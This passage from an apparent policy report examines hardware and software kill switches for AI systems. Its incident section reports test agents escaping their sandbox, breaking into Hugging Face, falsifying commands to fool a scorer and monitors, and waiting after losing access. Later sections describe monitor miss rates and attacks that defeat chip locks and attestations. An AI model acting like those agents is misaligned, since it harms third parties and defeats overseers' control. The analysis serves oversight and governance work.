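The stop also had to be fast. The Therac-25 shut itself off when it detected a fault, but it waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, and by then the patient had received the overdose. AECL later added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single high pulse, independently of the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had concluded that software alone couldn't keep the machine safe, and it also asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable.

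Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* (2017) that engineers were still replacing interlocks with software in aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants. Where they kept a hardware backup, they often put software in control of it, which gives up the independence that protected the Therac-20's patients. Leveson also writes that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the program did what its designers specified but they had specified the wrong thing. A circuit can have the same fault, since it will enforce a badly chosen rule as reliably as a good one.

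### Emergency stops and robots

Industrial machines use a simpler physical limit. European rules require an emergency stop on almost every machine, and the standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways of stopping:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The machine cuts power to its motors immediately |
| 1 | The machine brings itself to a controlled halt, then cuts the power |
| 2 | The machine brings itself to a controlled halt and leaves the power on |

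A JVL motor manual cites another clause of the standard, which requires a stop command to override a start command. The Therac-25 was less strict about many of its faults. After a fault that the software classed as minor, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, up to five times. One operator testified that messages about such faults were so common that she had become insensitive to them.

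Engineers treat the emergency stop as a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, calls it a "complementary protective measure" rather than a primary means of reducing risk. It prevents an injury only if someone sees the danger and reaches the button in time for the machine to stop.

An emergency stop suits a robot run by an AI model because the robot can strike someone only by moving. A button that cuts power to the motors stops the robot regardless of which model is sending the commands, whether someone has fine-tuned it, or whether it runs on the robot or on a server in another country. This makes Premise 4 much easier to satisfy, because the circuit only has to sit between the model and the motors. There is no comparable single point at which to block a fraudulent email, since any copy of a model on any chip could write it.

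Cutting the power can itself be dangerous. A two-legged robot may fall on somebody, and a robotic arm may drop what it is carrying. A controlled halt avoids this but depends on the controls working until the machine has stopped.

Limits can also apply while a robot is working. Young proposes bounds on a robot's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does, and compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips on current and can't be talked out of it. Speed limits are effective because the energy of a moving body rises with the square of its speed:

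$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

A 10 kg arm moving at 1 metre per second has 5 joules of kinetic energy. At a quarter of that speed it has about 0.3 joules, a sixteenth as much, so it does far less damage if it hits someone.

Force is harder to limit because useful work may require dangerous amounts of it. A care robot must exert about 785 newtons to lift an 80 kg patient, and the same force against the patient's chest could injure them badly. A fixed limit low enough to prevent that injury would also leave the robot unable to lift the patient.

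Other dangers involve no excessive speed or force. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physical safety filter can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, because the robot may move slowly and touch nobody while giving the knife to a small child. The paper separates the safety of a robot's movements from the safety of its decisions, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. It adds a third requirement, that people can understand and predict what the robot will do.

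Training a model to make better decisions has the opposite weakness. Kim and colleagues argue that even a well-trained model can fail in an unfamiliar situation, and if nothing checks its commands before they reach the motors, the robot carries out the mistake. Separate software that judges plans by their meaning can reject a plan involving the knife, but may be too slow to prevent a collision. They therefore propose two gates. The first screens the model's plan and requests another if it is unsafe, and the second checks each movement against physical limits just before the robot makes it. They leave much of the detail to future research. A simple circuit is well suited only to the second gate. The first has to assess the situation, so it will probably contain a trained model.

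European law already allows for trained safety components. According to a European Parliament summary, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an outside body to assess those whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The regulation lists them as higher-risk products, alongside mechanical ones such as vehicle lifts.

### The cost of a rule that nobody can correct

Some advocates argue in online forums that a model can unlearn whatever it learns, so developers should put the most important prohibitions in firmware that nobody can change. The model would propose actions, and the firmware would block the harmful ones.

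The starting claim is too strong. Fine-tuning removes habits such as refusal quite easily, but only for someone who can change the weights. One part of the proposal is sound. Its stop command is an ordinary emergency stop, which halts the motors directly instead of relying on the model to comply.

The prohibitions are more doubtful. In one version, the firmware halts a robot if an action is more than 65% likely to kill someone. The firmware can easily compare a number with 65%, and no prompt can change the result. But to estimate that number, the robot must recognise people and predict what will happen to them, which in practice requires a trained model. Anyone who can retrain or fool that model can get a dangerous action past the firmware, just as fine-tuning could suppress the warning word.

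The threshold might also be too high. An action with a 60% chance of killing somebody passes this rule, though the proposal also scores harms separately, which might catch it. The author concedes that nobody could correct an error in an immutable rule, but prefers this to a system that somebody could update to be unsafe. That preference is reasonable if the error makes the robot refuse too much, but a threshold set too high would permanently allow dangerous actions that the rule should block.

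Being able to repair a system has its own risks. Because software was easy to change, AECL was encouraged to treat each accident as a separate small problem. After the Tyler accidents, the company worked on fixing the bug that caused them, but in January 1987 a different software error led to another overdose, in Yakima, Washington. Leveson and Turner argue that fixing each flaw as it appeared did not make the machine safe, because complex software always has another bug.

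AECL took more than two years after the Tyler accidents to complete the full remedy, even though there were only eleven machines. The final plan had more than 20 changes to hardware and software. Engineers could at least add a circuit board to a Therac-25, but they can't add circuits to a finished chip. If a rule in the chip's circuits turned out to block legitimate work or miss a serious harm, its owners might have to live with the fault for the years it takes to design and install new chips.

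One compromise is to fix a generous limit in hardware and let software apply a stricter one. A circuit might limit the 10 kg arm to 1 metre per second, while software slows it to a quarter of that near people. If that is still too fast, a software update can lower it. If the software fails, the circuit still caps the speed, but a collision could carry 16 times as much energy as one at the software limit. If the hardware limit is too low for some job, the hardware has to be replaced.

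Another option is to make the enforcement permanent and the rules replaceable. Kim and colleagues want guardrails that people can update but that a robot can't bypass while acting. A chip could do this by accepting new rules only if they carry a valid signature. Petrie's design is similar, in that the counter never changes but the licences do. Developers could then correct a bad threshold in a day, but whoever held the signing key could also raise it to 100%.

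How permanent a rule should be depends on how likely it is to need changing. The rule that a Therac-25 should never fire its X-ray beam with the turntable in the wrong position will hold for as long as the machine exists, but a list of what counts as dangerous advice may be out of date within months.

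## What triggers a shutdown, and does it stop every copy?

A circuit that can halt a chip in a microsecond does nothing until something sets it off. Petrie's counter does this by itself when it reaches zero, but no counter can tell that a model has started breaking into somebody's computers. For harms like that, a person or a program has to notice the problem and then decide to stop the model. The time from the first harmful act to the end of the model's work is the sum of four delays:

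$$T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{deliver}} + T_{\text{halt}}$$

A shutdown has four stages: detection lasts until a person or a monitoring system notices the problem, decision until someone with authority orders a stop, delivery until the order reaches the machine, and halting until the machine stops.

Resistance to interference is a better reason than speed to put the shutdown switch in the chip, because a faster switch may barely shorten the total delay. Suppose a monitoring program notices a problem after 20 minutes, staff take 30 minutes to decide, and the order takes one second to arrive. If a software command then needs 10 seconds to stop the model, the total is 3,011 seconds. A circuit that halts the model in a microsecond reduces the total to about 3,001 seconds, a saving of 0.3%. The circuit helps far more if the software command fails, for instance because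 an agent has taken control of the operating system.

A dead man's switch shuts hardware down when its licence expires, so no shutdown command has to reach it. But somebody must still notice the problem and decide to refuse the next licence, and the hardware can keep running until the current one runs out.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. OpenAI had not intended this. It was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

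OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

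OpenAI published its own technical report, which supplies most of the dates below. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during research runs | An internal team saw some of this at about the time it happened |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network, which set off an alert | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that they didn't need to stop it |
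| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared software service until it failed | Staff rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private data | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out |
| 19 July | Set off an alert at 12:03 through activity inside OpenAI's network | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
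| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack and blocked new ExploitGym runs |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the family of models behind most of the attack, then found and shut down one more version |

Detection took the longest. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems on the afternoon of 11 July, and OpenAI's alert came almost eight days later. That alert concerned separate activity in OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected the two only after it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face.

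According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June the alert worked and people investigated it, so the failure was in what they decided to do next. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

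Staff began stopping the test five hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and OpenAI had not knowingly ended it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including some that had been coordinating the others. The investigators think an outside process probably killed them, but couldn't establish which one or why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July by revoking their access. Redwood Research's copy of the investigation describes agents that noticed their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait, so they were still running after the attack ended.

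The dates of OpenAI's response come only from OpenAI. The outside researchers spent six days at the company and read about 1,300 agent transcripts, but their remit did not include checking the company's response. They accepted no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) independently supports the account of the intrusion itself, since it described the intrusion four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

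### What a switch in the chip would have changed

A chip-level switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because the staff who could have stopped the test saw no need to. Nor would it have helped between 11 and 13 July, when nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. A licence counter would have kept receiving licences, because the licensing authority would have had no reason to refuse OpenAI, a legitimate user of the chips.

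The switch could have shortened only the last delay, which began at 17:37 on 19 July. It might have been useful then because agents had gained control of some of the underlying machines, and software on a machine that an intruder controls may not stop when ordered to. OpenAI's staff managed with ordinary tools. Within hours they had removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 file stores the agents had used for messages.

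OpenAI's main changes since then are to how it detects worrying activity and decides whether to pause it. It is extending a system that monitors a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the test carried on.

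An hour would have been fast enough to limit the damage. OpenAI reports that the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is its judgement of its own product, made with hindsight. The page would have helped only if the people who received it had acted differently from those on call in June.

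OpenAI is building two more tools. One would end a test automatically if nobody answers a page, and the other would halt every run of a chosen type across the company. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes OpenAI as saying its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

### When a trained model raises the alarm

OpenAI's monitor is a trained model, as were the tools that caught the intruders at Hugging Face. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face uses a large language model to pick out important signals from routine security data. A hardware switch that waits for such a monitor relies on training for detection, the step with the longest delay in the incident.

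These monitors miss many attacks. According to Axios, Anthropic tested one on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitor caught eight of them every time, 12 only some of the time, and the other 20 never. Overall, it therefore caught between 92 and 188 of the 400 attempts, or 23% to 47%. Anthropic reported these results in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and later monitors may do better. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

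An agent may also try to mislead whatever is watching it. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts, making a command look like something else. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed altered the logs its monitors see. Both can be true, because a log can accurately record a misleading command. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, and they discussed the deception openly in their chains of thought. A monitor that read those chains would have had a good chance of catching it, but this safeguard depends on models continuing to reason so openly.

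### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms if dangerous sessions were rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company runs a million sessions, ten of which are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions, a higher rate than in Anthropic's test, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous sessions | Harmless sessions |
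|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 1,000 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 998,990 |

Of about 1,009 alarms, only nine (0.9%) are real. The monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless sessions, but there are so many of these sessions that the false alarms outnumber the real cases. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would still leave about 100 false alarms for the nine real ones.

Suppose every alarm automatically shut down the whole service. If the million sessions were one day's use, an alarm would come about every 86 seconds, and a service that took two minutes to restart would hardly ever be running. Having people check every alarm before shutting anything down would avoid this, but at half an hour each, the checks would take about 500 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

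Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as on the danger. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $D$ the harm that a stop prevents when it is, and $C$ the cost of stopping when it isn't. Stopping on the alarm does more good than harm, on average, if

$$pD > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{D}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With nine real alarms for every 1,000 false ones, stopping is justified only if the harm it prevents is at least about 111 times the harm a needless stop causes. Pausing one session easily meets this threshold, since a needless pause delays one user by a few minutes and a real alarm might concern a break-in. Shutting down the whole service rarely does, because a needless shutdown interrupts everyone, perhaps including hospitals and other customers who depend on the model.

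This is why graded responses suit uncertain alarms. The company could pause the flagged session at once, then run a second check that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. If the two checks' errors are independent, about eight real alarms and ten false ones remain. People could review those 18 in about nine hours of work and stop more of the service if they found a connected attack. On average, the second check lets through one dangerous session that the first check flagged. If the checks are similar models trained on similar data, their errors may also overlap, and more false alarms would remain.

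Some commercial tools already let operators choose how much to stop. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a tool from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or an entire company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. A chip-level switch is less precise because one chip may serve many customers' sessions at once. Ma and Forzani's throttling circuit slows the chip instead of stopping it, but it still affects every session on that chip.

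An automatic full stop still makes sense where false alarms are rare or do little damage and the harm happens too fast for people to intervene. The Therac-25's radiation beam met both conditions. A model stealing its own weights might also qualify if a physical limit on outgoing data triggered the alarm, rather than another model's output.

### Stopping one machine and stopping every copy

Suppose 100 machines each run a copy of a model, and an order to stop works on each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of them stop is

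$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

There is a 63% chance that at least one copy keeps running. For a 99% chance of stopping them all, the order would need about a 99.99% chance of working on each machine.

In practice the failures may not be independent. If all the orders pass through one control system that works 99% of the time, all the copies stop with probability 0.99 and otherwise none do. Adding a second route that shares no parts with the first makes shutdown much more reliable. If each route fails independently on 1% of machines, both fail on only 0.01%, which gives the required 0.9999. One route could be a switch in the chip and another the data centre's power supply. This redundancy is a stronger reason for a chip-level switch than the few seconds it might save.

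How much one surviving copy matters depends on what it can reach. If it can't reach other machines, the shutdown order has stopped 99% of the work. If it can access the weights and spare computers, it might start new copies.

A copy can mean a file of weights on a disk or the weights loaded into a group of chips, and one loaded set can serve many agents at once. Stopping an agent leaves the weights loaded for the next one, and switching off the chips doesn't delete the file. Agents can also leave behind material that other agents use. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access to a service by using material that earlier agents had left there.

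An operator can stop only the copies it knows about. OpenAI had reported that every run of the responsible model family was shut down by 23 July, but six days later it identified another version still in light use. If a single company can lose track of a model on its own machines, a complete count of copies around the world is unlikely.

| How the model is deployed | Who can stop it | What a switch in the chip would add | What might keep running |
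|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by its developer | The developer | A second way to stop it if the software fails | Forgotten or stolen copies |
| Downloaded weights | Each person who runs a copy | A way to refuse licences, if somebody knows which chips to refuse | Copies on chips without a switch |
| Inside a robot | Anyone who can reach the emergency stop | A way to stop the computing, though not necessarily the movement | Other robots with the same model |
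| On chips already sold without a switch | Whoever controls the machine or its power | Nothing, unless a firmware update can add a licence check | Any model that fits on the chips |

A developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone without special hardware. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all of them instead of only the people the order covered, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month and Anthropic restored the models.

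Downloaded weights have no such central point, since the publisher can't recall the copies people already have. A small model may run on a single desktop computer, outside any data centre whose operator might cooperate. Chip licences would help only if the computer had a licensed chip and the licensing authority learned what that chip was running.

An emergency stop works on one robot at a time, so stopping a whole fleet is harder. If the robots take their commands from a model on a remote server, the operator can cut them all off at once, but each robot needs a simple local rule for what to do when it loses its connection, such as lowering its load and coming to rest. If each robot carries its own copy of the model, the stop has to reach every robot. In either case, halting the AI chip is enough only if a separate controller can bring the robot's body to a safe position.

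The longest-lasting gap may be the chips already in use, which have no shutdown switch. Developing new chips and replacing most of the old ones would take roughly four to eight years, and until then anyone who wants to avoid the switch can use an older chip.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to be able to stop their models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It would apply to an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill would cover the system only if the company also offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland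 Security would revise these definitions annually.

The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It does not require a switch in the chip, and a company could meet all these duties with software and control over its own servers. Anadolu explains that the government would not have its own shutdown button, because the company would carry out any order.

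The department could issue an emergency order after determining that one of the following had happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator had not intended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
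- It escaped control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

Several of these triggers depend on judgements that no circuit could make. Someone would have to determine what the developer intended and whether the system had concealed something, probably by reading logs with the help of other models.

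The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. When writing its rules, the department would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to take graded measures when there is a credible risk of an incident. These include slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one ability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to weigh the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. Graded measures suit the likely rate of false alarms better than an all-or-nothing switch would.

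After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, tell affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model but also makes the shutdown reversible. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though the order would stay in force meanwhile. It could later go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

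Companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The bill sets no limit on how long they may take to become aware. If a company noticed an incident after eight days and took the full 15 days to report it, the department might first hear of it 23 days after it began, unless the victim spoke up sooner.

It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. Anadolu notes that the emergency powers generally concern behaviour outside testing, and the attack began inside a test. OpenAI had also never offered customers the model responsible for most of the attack. But the bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that the agents had left any such environment once they were inside another company's systems. The second model involved, GPT-5.6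 Sol, was also on sale.

The definition of a covered company refers to hosted services and similar arrangements, so it may also leave out a developer that only publishes weights for others to download and run. The department would have to consider how developers make weights available when it revises the definitions, but no rule can give a developer the technical ability to stop a copy on a stranger's computer.

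### Objections to the bill and its current status

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes him as saying it was "very unlikely" to provide an immediate answer to computer intrusions. The July incident supports him, since OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until at least a week after the attack. But the duty to maintain a working stop doesn't depend on how fast the government acts. A month after the incident, OpenAI was still developing a way to halt tests across the whole company, which suggests that even a leading developer can lack part of what the bill would require.

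Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. That could happen if regulators accepted a written statement that a shutdown button existed. The bill provides for audits and inspections only to confirm that a company has carried out an emergency order. A regular drill that measured all four delays would be a better test, and the department could try to include one in its rules. Thierer's other objections are that American companies would bear costs that their foreign rivals wouldn't, and that officials could abuse a power to shut down communications technology.

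DW, the German broadcaster, points out that the law would still rely on the cooperation of profit-seeking private companies. The heavy fines give companies a reason to cooperate, but fines don't help if a model has learned to get around a company's controls. Supporters answer that the current situation is worse. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models.

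On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. His party had just elected him chair of its House caucus, which will give him more influence over the next Congress's agenda if he has to reintroduce the bill.

### The stop button in European law

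Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act has its own stop requirement, which applies to systems based on their use rather than their development cost. It covers high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Once the rules for these uses apply, providers will have to design their systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The safe-state requirement resembles the controlled stops of industrial machines, and a sudden power cut would not always satisfy it.

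The overseer doesn't have to wait for deaths, large losses or a government order. A bank employee who notices a credit-scoring system producing strange results, and has the authority to act, could stop it that afternoon. But this would stop only the bank's system, and the same underlying model could go on scoring applicants at other banks. An order under the American bill could stop a developer's model for all the customers the developer hosts. Neither Article 14 nor the American bill specifies whether the stop is in software or in a circuit.

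## How can protective hardware be defeated or misused?

Code in mask ROM can't be changed after the chip is made, so any mistake in it is permanent. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for an error in the read-only start-up code of Apple's phones from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. Apple built these phones to start only software it had signed. Anyone who could connect a phone to an ordinary computer could bypass that check with checkm8, which was free to download. The effect ended when the phone restarted, and the exploit didn't by itself reveal the owner's passcode, which a separate processor protects on most of these models.

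Apple could not correct the code on phones it had already sold, but it could make the exploit less useful. From iOS 14, the separate processor on some affected models does not unlock the owner's data after the kind of start-up the exploit needs. The exploit did not work on the A12 chip, introduced in 2018, or on later chips, so owners needed a newer phone to be fully protected from it.

A similar mistake in an AI chip would be worse for a regulator, because the chip's owner may be the one exploiting it and would not want to replace the chip. OpenTitan's patchable section of ROM reduces this risk, but a thief with the signing key could change anything that a signed patch can repair.

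### Failures of trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed to protect code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. Several proposals for governing AI chips rely on one to produce honest attestations. The record is discouraging. Ansari calls the history of Intel's version, SGX, cautionary and lists earlier failures including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Researchers have since found more:

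| Attack | Guarantee lost | Access and cost | Vendor's reply | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Secrecy of data in SGX; honesty of attestations from AMD's SEV-SNP | Physical access to the server; about $50 of parts | Intel and AMD: physical attacks are out of scope | Requires new hardware |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Secrecy of the keys that sign attestations on newer Intel and AMD servers | Physical access and an administrator's privileges; under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: physical attacks are out of scope | No complete repair for existing processors |
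| StackWarp (2026) | Integrity of protected virtual machines on AMD servers | An administrator's control of the server; no special equipment | AMD rated the severity low | AMD supplied updates |

Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and StackWarp from CISPA, a German security institute. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, matters most for AI because NVIDIA's protected mode for AI chips relies partly on the trusted execution environment of the server's main processor. The researchers could use keys taken from that processor to make a model appear to run under protection when it had none. An attestation shows only that somebody used the right key, so anyone who extracts the key can produce a valid attestation for software that the machine never ran.

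Intel and AMD have a reasonable case for calling physical attacks out of scope. They sell these features mainly to protect cloud customers from other customers and from intruders, and a cloud company can lock its buildings. A regulator who suspects the cloud company itself needs a different product, because the company has physical access to the chips. Ansari quotes a RAND report that found the security features of NVIDIA's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

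### Remote attackers, owners and states

A remote intruder or a model running on the machine can act only through software and messages, so neither could have used checkm8 or the two attacks from 2025 without a person to handle the equipment. However, a model that had taken over the server's operating system might be able to use StackWarp. On this evidence, hardware can be a strong barrier against a misbehaving model even where it is a weak barrier against the machine's owner.

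A device's owner can attack it in private and take as long as necessary. Ansari expects an ordinary business that wants to avoid a licence to look for weaknesses in firmware or disguise its work, and thinks existing techniques can in principle counter both methods. A well-funded group could also physically attack selected chips with equipment that anyone can buy. The lock doesn't have to stop every attack by either, as long as breaking it costs more than complying.

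That cost depends on how much of the work the attacker must repeat for each chip. If finding a method costs $F$ and applying it costs $c$ per chip, then unlocking $N$ chips costs

$$\frac{F}{N} + c$$

for each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $F$ is $50 million and $c$ is $2,000. Unlocking 100 chips costs $502,000 each, which makes no sense, but unlocking 10,000 costs only $7,000 each. A project with a billion dollars, like the one Petrie designs against, could easily afford that. Publication makes matters worse for the defender, since everyone after the first attacker pays only $c$. For checkm8, $c$ was close to zero.

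A state may have laboratories that can edit the circuits of a finished chip, though Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more about a state planting a weakness during design or manufacture, because the weakness would then be in every chip in the production run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that need more research.

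### When evidence of tampering is enough

No one can guarantee that a state won't break into a chip it possesses, so Ansari recommends a lower standard, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear material. The hardware would be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find later. A government that has signed an agreement would then have to weigh the consequences of being caught.

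Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a government has altered a fraction $f$ of its chips and inspectors examine $n$ at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is about

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a tenth of the chips have been altered, inspecting a sample of 44 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one, but if only one in a hundred has been altered, inspectors need a sample of 459 for the same chance. Both figures assume that alterations always leave visible traces and that inspectors sample from a complete register, because a chip missing from the register can never be selected.

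An emergency stop has to work at the moment somebody uses it. If inspectors visit every six months and an owner disables the stop the day after a visit, the traces of tampering may go unseen for almost six months. If a model on those chips starts attacking a power grid in the meantime, the order to stop will fail, and inspectors will only learn why afterwards. The threat of being caught may still deter an owner from disabling the stop, but it would have little effect on one who expected to gain more from the chips than any penalty could take away.

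Some designs try to react to tampering as it happens. The sealed enclosures proposed for FlexHEGs would erase the chip's secret keys when they detected an intrusion, and could also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. This approach is better suited to an emergency stop, because tampering would leave the chip unusable. However, a faulty sensor or a careless repair could also destroy an expensive chip.

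### Thousands of separate blocks

Petrie responds to much of this by arguing that his design reverses the usual situation, in which a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. With thousands of security blocks spread through the chip, an attacker must defeat each one without damaging the circuits around it.

Suppose an attacker can defeat any single block cleanly 99.9% of the time, and one failure ruins the chip. With 10,000 blocks, the chance of success is

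$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045$$

or about 1 in 22,000. With 1,000 blocks it is 37%, so the number of blocks matters a great deal. Time is an obstacle too. Unlocking 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take 100 million edits, and a machine that made one a minute would need 190 years. Petrie adds that the parts of a modern AI chip are smaller than most circuit-editing tools can work on precisely.

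The calculation depends on how many blocks an attacker is assumed to need to defeat. Petrie says in one place that an attacker must get past every block and in another that disabling a majority would be enough. The number needed depends on how well a damaged chip can work. NVIDIA sells the H100 with 132 of the design's 144 main processing units switched on, partly so that chips with a few faulty units are still usable. An attacker might likewise give up on some parts of a chip and use the rest.

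The blocks also have to fail independently, but identical blocks may not, because a mistake in the circuit that checks licences would appear in all 10,000. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on one chip, with different signature methods and some blocks that use no cryptography at all. The blocks without cryptography would compare licences with a store of secret bits, which each licence partly reveals. He estimates that after five years of use, such a block would resist guessing for about a year. Mixing designs would help against a mathematical breakthrough or a design error, but would add more circuits to check.

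Having many blocks can also hurt an honest owner, because any of them might jam. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a jammed one. Petrie expects chip makers to control this risk with the methods they use for other circuits. Nobody has built the blocks into an AI chip, so nobody has measured how often they jam, checked a real layout for paths that bypass them, or let a hostile laboratory attack one. Petrie's argument gives good reason to expect that unlocking chips one at a time would be hard, but this is untested.

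### The people who hold the keys

Adding more blocks does not protect against someone who can issue genuine licences. A thief who copied the authority's private key could sign unlimited licences, and every block would accept them. If the blocks hold only public keys, as in Petrie's main design, that private key is a better target than anything on the chip.

If the authority lost the key, the chips would use up their remaining allowances and never run again, because the public key in mask ROM can't be replaced. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. He also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were divided into 200 batches, each key would cover 5,000 chips, so stealing one key would unlock fewer than the 10,000 chips he is trying to keep locked. This works only if the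 authority doesn't store all 200 keys together.

The holder of a key may also misuse it, or act under pressure. A court could order a company to refuse licences to a customer, a government could demand that it stop a foreign rival's chips, and a criminal could threaten an employee. The chip responds the same way whether a licence is refused because of danger, for money or in a trade dispute. Ansari says that academic and open-source research could be suppressed, and that established AI companies could gain influence over the body that decides who may compute.

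Someone who wants to shut down a country's AI chips doesn't need the key. They could attack the service that signs licences or the networks that deliver them, and keep the attack going until the chips' allowances run out. Longer licences would give the authority more time to recover, but would also delay a legitimate shutdown.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

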